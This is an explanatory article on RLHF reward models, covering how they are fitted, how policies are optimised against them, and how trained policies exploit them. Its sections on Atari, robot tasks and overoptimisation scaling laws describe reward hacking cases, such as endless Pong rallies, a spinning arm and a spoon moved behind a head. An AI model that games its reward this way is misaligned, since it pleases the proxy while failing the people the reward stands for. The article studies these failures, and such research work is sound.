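# From rule-based rewards to learned reward models: how the models are trained, used in RLHF and exploited

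## Reward rules, reward models and policy optimisation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of its outputs. People compare responses to the same prompt, a second neural network learns to predict which response they prefer, and the language model then learns to produce responses that this network scores highly. The method grew out of work on video games and simulated robots. After OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 in 2022, it became a standard stage in building chat assistants.

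The second network is the reward model, which approximates a judgement that nobody can write down as a formula. Often, however, developers have something close to a formula, such as the correct answer to a sum, a set of tests for a program, or a list of things a good refusal should avoid. They use these explicit rules at several points in RLHF. Sometimes a team even trains a reward model to reproduce a rule it could have applied directly, which is occasionally wasteful.

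### The pipeline

The policy is the language model being trained. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y, and training changes those probabilities. A reward r(x, y) is a number that represents the quality of the response.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, whose method many later systems adapted. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 preference pairs (a prompt, a better response and a worse one), and OpenAI trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on such pairs. In the last step, the policy answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The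 reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more probable.

The design relies on comparisons largely because comparing two answers is easier than writing a good one. But the comparisons are noisy. The contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of them, so even an excellent reward model's preferences would differ from any given contractor's on many pairs.

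### Two meanings of "rule-based"

The literature uses "rule-based reward" for two things. One is a programmatic rule, which is ordinary code such as a game score, an exact-match check on a final answer, or a unit test. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this stage of training, uses the term this way, for a reward that a deterministic program returns. Training against such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

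A written rule is a criterion in natural language, such as "refusals should not be judgmental", that a person or model must apply. In 2024, OpenAI gave the name Rule Based Rewards to a system in which a language model applies such rules. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses the more careful term "semi-verifiable" for rewards in which a judge model marks each written criterion as met or unmet.

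Rules written as code and rules written in natural language produce errors in different ways. Code gives the same response the same score every time, and when the score is wrong, someone wrote the wrong check. A person or a model must interpret a natural-language rule to produce a score, which can introduce errors even before anyone trains a reward model.

### Four routes from a rule to a learned reward

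The most direct way to train a reward model from a rule is to let the rule label the preference pairs. In mathematics, the chosen response has the right final answer and the rejected response has a wrong one, and no person looks at either. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, gives an example from instruction following. The prompt asks for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A model writes one poem with that constraint in its prompt and one without, and the poem that obeys the constraint becomes the chosen response. An outcome reward model instead learns from single responses that a checker has marked 1 or 0, and predicts the probability that an answer is correct.

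A company can also write rules for labellers that define what counts as a better answer. The labellers, who may be people or a language model, apply these rules to pairs of responses. OpenAI's contractors worked from detailed instructions of this kind. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, mentions a code-generation system whose reward model was trained on GPT-3.5's answers to fixed yes-or-no questions about code quality. A reward model trained this way learns to imitate the labellers' interpretation of the rules, including any misreadings.

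Another possibility leaves the reward model alone and adds graded rules to its score. The policy then optimises a sum,

r(x, y) + w₁g₁(x, y) + w₂g₂(x, y) + …,

where each g is the grade for one rule and each w is a weight. The rule reaches the policy without passing through the preference data. The price is some tuning, because the weights have to suit whatever range of scores the reward model happens to produce.

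The last route uses checkable tasks to train a verifier or a judge. A verifier decides whether a response matches a known correct answer. A judge is a language model that evaluates responses by generating text or a verdict. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the judge reads two responses and a list of criteria, writes out its reasoning and names a winner. It receives a reward of 1 if its choice matches the dataset's preference label and 0 otherwise. A program can check this match even though it cannot check which of two open-ended answers is better.

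### Why anyone would model a rule they already have

The case against replacing a rule with a learned reward is that a program takes almost no compute to run and needs no second network. *What Broke & Why* also describes a learned reward as "an approximation the policy can find the holes in". Where the rule is right, a network trained to reproduce it can at best match it. A learned reward can therefore help only with responses that the rule cannot score or scores badly, or by providing information that the rule delivers too late.

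A check on the final answer gives only one bit of feedback, at the end of a solution that may run to thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). *DARL* (2026) describes such rewards as accurate but sparse. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a way to score individual steps. A model completes a partial solution N times, and the latest step's score is the fraction of completions that reach the reference answer. If six of eight do, the step scores 0.75. A network trained on many such fractions can score the steps of a new solution without this sampling.

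The check also needs a reference answer, so it can't score a question that lacks one, whereas a reward model needs only the prompt and the response. Matching is also brittle, since comparing strings against "1/2" will reject "0.5". *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the many equivalent ways of writing a mathematical answer as one reason such rules are hard to design. Small trained verifiers such as xVerify and TinyV are meant largely to accept correct answers that string matching rejects. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* cautions that although learned verifiers like these enrich the target, the target still comes from the original answer key.

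Programmatic rules exist for mathematics, code and countable constraints, but hardly any exist for judging whether advice was helpful.

Finally, some researchers train a reward model to reproduce a known rule because they can then check the model against that rule, whereas human preferences come with no known score to check against. If a game already has a score, they can hide it from the learner, use it to generate comparisons, train a reward model on those comparisons, and measure exactly how far the model departs from the real score.

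### Fitting the reward model

The usual reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced by a small linear one that outputs a single number. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives the standard loss for it from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. The assumption is that the probability of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

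P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Training then maximises the probability of the labels in the data, which amounts to minimising, for each pair,

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose a programmatic rule scores response A at 0.8 and response B at 0.3. A becomes the chosen response. The untrained reward model scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.5, so it has the order wrong. The difference is −0.3, the predicted probability that A wins is σ(−0.3) = 0.43, and the loss is −log 0.43 = 0.85. The slope of the loss is −0.57 with respect to A's score and +0.57 with respect to B's, where 0.57 is simply one minus the predicted probability. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so A's score goes up and B's goes down. With a step size of 0.5 applied to the scores themselves,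 A rises to 0.49 and B falls to 0.21. The order is now right, and the loss has dropped to 0.57. (A real update changes the network's weights, which all responses share, so the two scores need not move by equal amounts.)

This calculation used only the label that A won, not the rule's scores of 0.8 and 0.3. The label would have been the same if the scores had been 0.51 and 0.50. Further training on the pair will push the reward model's scores apart without limit, well past the true gap of 0.5. Human labels suffer less from this problem because people disagree. If 62% of labellers choose A, that percentage indicates the size of the gap. A deterministic rule gives the same label every time, so converting its scores to hard labels preserves only their order.

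One fix is to train towards a soft label, here σ(0.5) = 0.62 instead of 1, so that training stops widening the gap between the scores once it reaches 0.5. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin inside the loss, so that the scores of a pair with a large difference in ratings had to end up further apart. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns. Common practice is still to reduce each comparison to a chosen and a rejected response.

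The loss also stays the same if 100 is added to both scores, because the prediction depends only on their difference. Comparisons therefore determine the reward only up to a constant, which can differ between prompts because each comparison stays within one prompt. OpenAI dealt with this by shifting the InstructGPT reward model so that the contractors' example answers scored zero on average. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, recommends testing a reward model on held-out pairs and on downstream behaviour rather than reading its raw score as a measure of quality.

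### Scalar models and judges, pointwise and pairwise

The kind of reward model just described is a scalar reward model, which outputs a single number without an explanation. A judge, or generative reward model, writes text, so it can reason before deciding, and a developer can change its criteria by editing a prompt. However, *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that generative reward models typically return a yes or no or a score on a short scale, whereas a scalar model can make finer distinctions between responses.

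Either type can be pointwise, scoring one response at a time, or pairwise, taking two responses and picking the better one. The standard scalar model is trained on pairs but is still pointwise, and scoring each response separately makes it convenient in reinforcement learning. Ranking 64 responses takes 64 pointwise scores, or 2,016 comparisons if a pairwise model compares every pair. The production chat system in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) uses both kinds of model. Pointwise scores guide the training, and both models then measure win rates, to guard against a policy that has only learned to score well on one of them.

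Pointwise and pairwise judging measure slightly different things. When *RankJudge* (2026) ranked a set of judge models by their pointwise and by their pairwise verdicts, the two rankings correlated at 0.81, so they were similar but some models changed places. A pointwise cut-off that holds across prompts also depends on a per-prompt constant that training with the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine. This is a problem for some uses of pointwise scores in thresholding and filtering, which *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* recommends.

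When a rule already supplies numerical scores, a reward model can be trained with a loss on the scores themselves or on the differences between scores for the same prompt. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed both options in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, using squared-error losses, which preserve the size of the gap between scores. Fitting differences cancels any part of the score that depends only on the prompt. Fitting absolute scores uses more information when the responses to a prompt are too similar for comparisons to be very informative. For linear models, neither approach is better in general.

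In the language-model experiment, simple linear scorers learned to reproduce the scores of three existing reward models from 800 prompts. With 64 or more scored responses per prompt, scorers fitted to score differences picked better responses in all three cases. At 512 responses, they reduced the shortfall from the best available response by 10 to 24%. Having people grade 512 responses to one prompt would be too expensive, but a programmatic rule can do it at almost no cost, so the result is more relevant to learning from rules than from people.

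### Optimising the policy

The simplest objective for policy optimisation is to maximise the average reward. A learned reward is a proxy for the true reward, the quality it is meant to measure, and is reliable only near the responses the reward model was trained on. A policy is reward hacking when it earns a high proxy reward through errors in the reward model. Overoptimisation occurs when continued training raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls.

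RLHF therefore usually charges the policy for moving away from a reference model π₀, normally the fine-tuned model it started from:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x)).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average over the policy's own responses of log(π/π₀). It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy puts weight on responses that the reference model finds unlikely. The coefficient β sets the price. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the exact solution:

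optimal π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Take the two responses from before, with rewards 0.8 and 0.3, and suppose that they are the only ones possible and that the reference model gives each a probability of one half. At β = 1 the better response gets 62%. At β = 0.1 it gets over 99%. A constant added to both rewards cancels against Z(x), so the ambiguity left by the Bradley-Terry loss does no harm here. The scale of the rewards is another matter, since doubling them all has the same effect as halving β.

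The best value for the KL penalty coefficient, β, depends on the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used β = 0.05 by default but found that lowering it to 0.0325 improved results with 70-billion-parameter reward models and not with smaller ones.

No one can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. The methods below approach the optimum by sampling.

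In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the policy writes a response and the reward model scores it, usually only at the last token. Another network, the value model, estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. A token's advantage is roughly how much better the outcome was than that estimate. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. To keep these changes small, it divides each token's new probability by its probability under the policy that wrote the sample. Once an update has moved this ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, moving it further in the same direction doesn't improve the objective. Implementations usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward at each token. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so PPO needs a lot of memory.

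Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), removes the value model. For each question, the policy samples a group of responses, 64 in that paper. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the response gets that advantage. If one response in four is correct and the reward is 1 or 0, the correct one gets +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question provides no learning signal. GRPO also puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward.

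In the original paper, GRPO used a learned reward model whose training labels came from a rule that checked whether the final answer was correct. Surveys sometimes describe GRPO as needing no reward model. Wu does so, probably because DeepSeek's later R1 model made the combination of GRPO with programmatic rules famous. The original paper also reports that GRPO with the learned model did better on two benchmarks than repeatedly fine-tuning the policy on those of its answers that the rule accepted. This comparison doesn't show whether the reward model or the algorithm made the difference, because GRPO penalises wrong answers whatever the source of the reward, while the fine-tuning method weights all correct answers equally and never penalises wrong ones.

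Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model's weights. The reference model generates n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the top one. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the resulting policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, an expression that earlier papers had treated as exact. This limit is 1.84 for n = 16, but the true divergence can be far lower. If there are only two equally likely responses, for example, it never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however large n is. They also showed that the selected response beats a fresh sample from the reference model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94% for n = 16. These wins are judged by the same reward used to select the response, so if that reward is a flawed proxy, a 94% win rate is compatible with answers that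 are no better than before.

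## Learning a game's score from comparisons: Atari and simulated robots

Atari games and simulated robot tasks have a built-in reward computed by a program, so researchers can hide it from the agent and compare a learned reward with the original. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, using eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They wanted a method for tasks with no built-in reward, but testing it on tasks that had one let them measure how much performance the method loses. They also used 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no built-in reward.

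Their synthetic labeller is a program that picks the clip with the higher built-in reward and records a tie when the rewards are equal. To make sure the policy learned about the task only through comparisons, they blacked out the score on the Atari screen and, in the driving game Enduro, the speedometer. They also hid when a life or an episode ended, because what ends a game reveals a lot about its aim.

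### Training the policy and the reward model together

Three processes run at the same time. The policy acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to earn more of the learned reward. A program cuts pairs of 1- to 2-second clips from the policy's recent behaviour and sends them to the labeller. The reward model trains on the labeller's growing set of comparisons, and each updated version immediately replaces the last as the policy's reward.

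The reward model scores every time step, and a clip's score is the sum of its step scores. The Bradley-Terry loss compares the sums for two clips. An Atari clip has 25 steps, so each label shows only which of two 25-step totals should be larger, and the network has to learn how much each step contributes.

The reward model is an ensemble of three networks. Each trains on its own random resample of the comparisons, and the average of their rescaled outputs becomes the reward. To choose which pairs to have compared, Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidates as they needed and kept those on which the networks' predictions varied most. In some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) extended the method but dropped the ensemble, because it slowed training and using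 it to choose pairs worked no better than choosing them at random.

People sometimes press the wrong key, even when the better clip is obvious. The loss allows for this by assuming that 10% of labels are random, which changes the predicted probability from σ(d) to 0.9σ(d) + 0.05, where d is the difference between the clips' scores. If the model scores one clip 10 points above the other but the label favors the lower-scoring clip, the standard loss is about 10, and it keeps growing with the gap. The adjusted loss never exceeds about 3, so one wrong label on an easy pair has a limited effect on the model.

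A quarter of the labels on the robot tasks compare behaviour from a policy that still acts at random, and the rate of new labels falls as training goes on. In the Atari games, the reward model trains on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that labels on new behaviour carry enough weight. The method has no equivalent of the KL penalty, because a policy that starts out acting at random has no good behaviour to preserve. The policy is protected from a faulty reward model because the reward model continues to receive comparisons of the policy's current behaviour.

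### How close the copies came

On all eight robot tasks, policies trained with 700 synthetic labels did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, although their results varied more between runs. With 1,400 labels, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward.

The Atari games were harder than the simulated robot tasks. In Pong and BeamRider, policies trained with 3,300 synthetic labels matched or came close to those trained on the true reward. In Seaquest and Q\*bert they eventually came close but learned more slowly, and in Space Invaders and Breakout they never matched them. In Enduro, policies barely improved with either the true or the learned reward, because a policy that drives at random hardly ever overtakes another car.

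The comparison is demanding because a policy trained on the true reward receives it at each of 50 million steps, whereas 5,500 pairs of clips cover at most 275,000 steps, or about half a percent of the play.

Christiano and colleagues also had contractors compare pairs of clips, which took them 3 to 5 seconds per pair. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were clearly better. In most Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse. The policy trained on human labels never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, training on human labels produced a better policy than training on the true reward. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so small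 differences are weak evidence.

### Can a copy be better than its source?

Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward models trained on 1,400 labels did better than the rule they were trained to imitate because their rewards were better shaped. Shaping means rewarding progress towards a goal as well as the goal itself. Each label covers a whole clip, so the steps just before a success also get credit, and the model learns to reward behaviour that usually leads to high reward. The policy then gets useful feedback earlier than it would from the original rule.

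This is plausible, but they did not test it. The advantage was slight, and the built-in robot rewards already give continuous feedback on things like speed and distance, so shaping has less to add.

Ant and Enduro show larger gains, but there the human contractors judged by rules that differed from the built-in rewards and happened to be easier to learn from. The instructions for Ant were to prefer a robot that was standing upright and to consider speed only as a tie-breaker. Ant's built-in reward also has a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. In Enduro, contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, whether or not the policy completed the pass.

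Ibarz and colleagues trained policies on nine Atari games using expert demonstrations and 6,800 synthetic labels, and compared the results with those of the same algorithm trained on demonstrations and the true score.

| Game | Average score, learned reward | Average score, true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
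| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

The learned reward did better than the game's own score in two games and worse in seven, sometimes by a wide margin. A learned reward that outperforms the score it imitates therefore looks like the exception, at least with this few labels.

Annotators' attempts to shape the reward could also backfire. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy sometimes got more reward by letting the ball go past and making an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, which the game's score doesn't penalise, and the policy became passive.

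### What comparisons leave out

The synthetic labeller knows the true reward, so it could report each clip's total and let the network fit those numbers. Christiano and colleagues tried this with a squared-error loss. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the numbers were hard to fit. In Atari they had clipped each reward to between −1 and 1, which removes that difficulty, and neither method was consistently better.

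Comparisons are convenient, but they don't record how much better one clip is than another. Summing rewards over each clip recovers a little of this information. If a clip with one large reward beats a clip with three small ones, the large reward must be worth more than the three small ones combined, but the model can only learn this if the data contains such a pair. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that shoots enemies, picks up divers and has to surface for air. The trained policy never learned to surface. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to the hidden episode endings, which made the penalty for running out of air too small, and to labels that didn't convey how much more a full load of rescued divers is worth than a few more enemies shot.

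Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, recover some of this information by ranking the comparisons themselves, from the clearest preference to the closest call. The ranking can come from any signal of strength, such as how quickly a person answered, how many annotators agreed or, where the true reward is known, the actual gap. Let s₁ be the reward model's gap for a clear comparison and s₂ its gap for a close one. The probability of the observed ranking is

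exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1),

where each 1 stands for a dummy entry with a gap of zero that always comes last. With only one comparison, this reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. With two, gaps of 2 for the clear comparison and 0.5 for the close one give a probability of 0.46. Swapping the gaps gives 0.14. The Bradley-Terry loss is the same either way, because it adds up one term per comparison and ignores which comparison was the clearer. And because the method uses the order of the gaps and ignores their size, widely varying rewards should trouble it less than they trouble regression.

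The gains are clearest in small artificial datasets. Kaufmann and colleagues simulated 50 error-free choices, with shorter response times for larger gaps. Ranking raised accuracy on new pairs from 77.7% to 82.1%, and the correlation between true and predicted gaps from 0.53 to 0.67.

They then tested policies on three simulated robots and a driving task, using the true gap in reward as the signal. The final reward was higher than with the Bradley-Terry loss on three of the four tasks and lower on the other. But each task had only five runs, and most differences were well within the noise. The swimming robot, for example, averaged 168 against 21, but the 95% confidence interval around the 168 was about ±200.

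With human judgements of text, ranking by agreement among four annotators raised a reward model's score on the benchmark RewardBench 2 from 52.6% to 55.6%. Using the same agreement as soft labels in the Bradley-Terry loss added only half a percentage point, which was not statistically significant. Using response times lowered the score, possibly because annotators were also filling in other questions while being timed.

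### What happens when the labels stop

Christiano and colleagues also ran a version in which all the labels came from the beginning of training, and it did badly. The policy's behaviour changes as it learns, so a reward model trained only on early clips captures just part of the true reward, and maximising that part can produce odd results. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

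The reward model may have learned about losing points but not about winning them because a beginner at Pong loses many points and wins few. All the labels were correct, but labelling throughout training would have also covered clips of endless rallies, and any clip in which the agent won a point would have ranked above them.

Reward models trained on more than early data can also fail. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from their most successful runs, froze them and trained new policies from scratch. In no game did the new policies do significantly better than those trained alongside their reward model, even though a complete reward model should make the task easier than one that is still learning. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. The predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed, which is a clear case of overoptimisation.

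The frozen models were trained on labels from an entire successful run, but they received no further labels to correct for the new policy's behaviour. When the reward model keeps learning, an exploit shows up in the clips as soon as the policy uses it often, and the labeller marks it down. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in performance from such exploits during ordinary training, especially with noisy labels, but found persistent reward hacking only with frozen models.

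They trace some of the exploits to timing. The learned reward generally tracked the true reward well over 1,000 steps, but less closely over 25. If a model gives reward slightly before the event that earns the points, a policy may be able to collect that reward, back away and approach again. Shaping also spreads credit over the preceding steps, so the same property may have helped some policies learn, but it can be a weakness once nobody is correcting the model.

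### Accurate on the test set, wrong about the cause

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested on three robot tasks whether a frozen reward model would be safe if it had enough clean data from a wide range of behaviour. The researchers replaced between none and all of an expert policy's actions with random ones, producing 324 recordings that ranged from skilled to hopeless. They used the true reward to label all 52,326 possible pairs without error. They then fitted a reward model to these labels, checked it on 1,770 new pairs, and trained a policy on it.

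| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward | What the policy learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with a robot arm | 97% | 10% | 83% | Fold the arm and spin |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 98% | 60% | 99% | Move the spoon towards and behind the head |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 93% | 1% | 97% | Swing the last part of the arm in circles |

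On the reaching task, the learned reward was 45.0 for the spinning arm and only 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward. The optimiser had therefore worked correctly, finding behaviour that the reward model scored highly.

The feeding task shows how a model can be so accurate and still fail. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, with negative values behind it. The true reward includes a term like −|d|, which is highest at the mouth. The model learned something closer to −d. The two are identical in front of the face, and nearly all the recordings approached from there. Ten centimetres behind the mouth, the true term is −10 and the learned one is +10. New test pairs came from the same kind of recording, so they almost never exposed this difference, but the policy exploited it.

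In the reaching task, fast-moving joints were slightly correlated with high reward in the data, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. Spinning produced speeds far beyond anything in the recordings, so even this small weight produced a large reward. Tien and colleagues could mostly fix this by removing inputs that have no effect on the true reward. This did not help in the feeding task, where the model misused an input that does affect the true reward.

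Test accuracy was a poor guide to the policy's behaviour, which depends on which pairs the reward model gets wrong and whether the policy can exploit the mistake. With noisy labels, some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. Ibarz and colleagues had seen the opposite in Enduro, where the score rises continuously with speed and very similar clips can differ by a point. Their reward model failed to separate many such pairs, and its loss was over four times the lowest possible value. But it had learned that crashes were bad, and the policy played well.

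HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot has to run, was an exception. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which leaves less room for confusion. With the largest dataset, the learned reward correctly ranked the expert above the policy trained on it. That policy still did poorly, which Tien and colleagues attributed to the reinforcement learning.

Tien and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first was a KL penalty to keep the policy near the reward model's training data, which they estimated with a classifier trained to distinguish the policy's behavior from that data. The policy appeared to exploit the classifier too, and did even worse. In language models, the penalty is computed directly from the probabilities of the policy and the reference model, so there is no extra learned network to exploit. The second remedy was to collect new labels for the latest policy's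 behavior over 50 rounds, but performance remained poor.

That seems to conflict with the Atari results, but this policy had already trained on a faulty reward before the first correction, whereas the Atari reward models received new labels from early in training. Tien and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it may show only that new labels are better at preventing an exploit than at undoing one.

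Labelling throughout training also requires running each new policy, which can be slow or dangerous outside a simulator. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) avoids this by using imagined outcomes. Language models write a small set of relevant measurements, such as the number of critically ill patients and the strictness of a lockdown. The labeller compares invented combinations of their values, and the method fits a weight to each measurement. When the labels came from a known true reward, the method needed substantially fewer comparisons than a neural network trained on a fixed set of real recordings.

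The small set of measurements should reduce the confusion that Tien and colleagues found, since it leaves out most irrelevant inputs. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the learned reward by how well it ranked 500 recordings, and did not train a policy on it. The recordings came from policies trained on the true reward, so they probably contain few of the strange behaviours that a flawed reward encourages. The synthetic labeller also relied on a conversion fitted to those same 500 recordings, which may have made the result look better than it should.

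## How far a learned reward can be optimised: experiments with a known true reward

Unlike Pong, conversation has no built-in score that researchers can hide from the policy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to label pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy models on the labels, and then optimised a policy against the proxies, whose errors it could exploit. Because the gold model scores responses at very little cost, they could track the true reward throughout optimisation, which would have been far too expensive with human labellers.

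The policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations. It generated 100,000 pairs of responses, and the response with the higher gold score in each pair was always labelled as preferred. The proxy reward models ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues shifted the gold scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero, and rescaled them to a variance of one.

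### The fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy, and R(d) the average gold score at that distance. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a₁ − b₁ · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a₂ − b₂ · log d)

The coefficients a₁ and a₂ describe how quickly optimisation raises the true reward, and b₁ and b₂ describe how quickly that benefit declines. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but β here already means the KL penalty coefficient.) All four coefficients depend on the proxy and its training data.

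For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a₁/(2b₁) and returns to its starting level of zero at twice that distance. With made-up values of a₁ = 1 and b₁ = 0.2, the peak is 1.25 at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25, or roughly the best of 1,400 samples. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a₂/b₂ − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, so its decline is more gradual. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so the formula can't be right for the very start of training.

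Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying various shapes, which is normally a reason for caution. But they chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held up well when they tested it up to n = 60,000. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score.

The first term can be explained by assuming that response quality follows a normal distribution. The best of n responses is then about √(2 log n) standard deviations above average, and the KL divergence of best-of-n is close to log n, so the gain grows with the square root of the divergence. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards that no policy with a KL budget of K can gain more than σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward.

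Noise in the proxy lowers this gain. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, only half of any increase in the proxy score is real. This kind of error makes optimisation less effective but never makes the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to distribution shift, where the policy produces responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

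Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, because a policy can change in many ways unrelated to the reward. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how much two methods have optimised. When the gold score is plotted against the proxy score instead, the two methods look much more alike, and reinforcement learning reaches a slightly higher peak gold score.

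In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the highest reward any method could reach at a given KL divergence. On a summarisation task and a safety task, best-of-n came close to this limit. PPO and GRPO fell well short, even after an extensive search for good settings. The experiment measured the same reward that the methods were optimising, so it shows how efficiently they increased that reward but can't show reward hacking.

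### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were harder to exploit. With 90,000 training comparisons, the coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, a₂ hardly changed, so a single coefficient, b₂, captured the benefit of a larger proxy.

More data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but going over the same data four times made no difference. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs are about equally robust, whether they reached that loss through size or through data.

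They did not find a clean formula for the effect of data, so Aouad and colleagues looked for one. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. As the number of comparisons, M, increased from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score under best-of-n rose in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99% of the variation, log M almost as much, and linear growth in M 57%. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

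That improvement is very slow, since doubling √(log M) from its value at 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion comparisons. The theory also implies that the KL budget should grow in line with log M, so ten times as many comparisons would justify at most about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted existing samples, and have not tested the law on policies trained by reinforcement learning or on human preferences.

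A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimisation because it performed better to begin with. It did not exploit the proxy more than the smaller policy did. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

At any given KL divergence, a policy trained with a KL penalty had a higher proxy score than one trained without it, but no higher gold score. The penalty made training settle sooner, so it worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings, and they left the penalty out of their other experiments.

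They also used their formula to predict the value of collecting new labels during training. Suppose developers divide a total distance d into k equal stages and train a new proxy on fresh labels before each stage. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, each stage gains (d/k) · (a₂ − b₂ · log(d/k)). The total is

d · (a₂ − b₂ · log d + b₂ · log k),

which is b₂ · d · log k more than a single stage achieves. The prediction fits the Atari experience that labels are more useful when they keep coming. However, nobody had tested the two assumptions, and the formula must fail at some point because the gain would otherwise grow without limit as k increased.

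### What a gold model can't show about people

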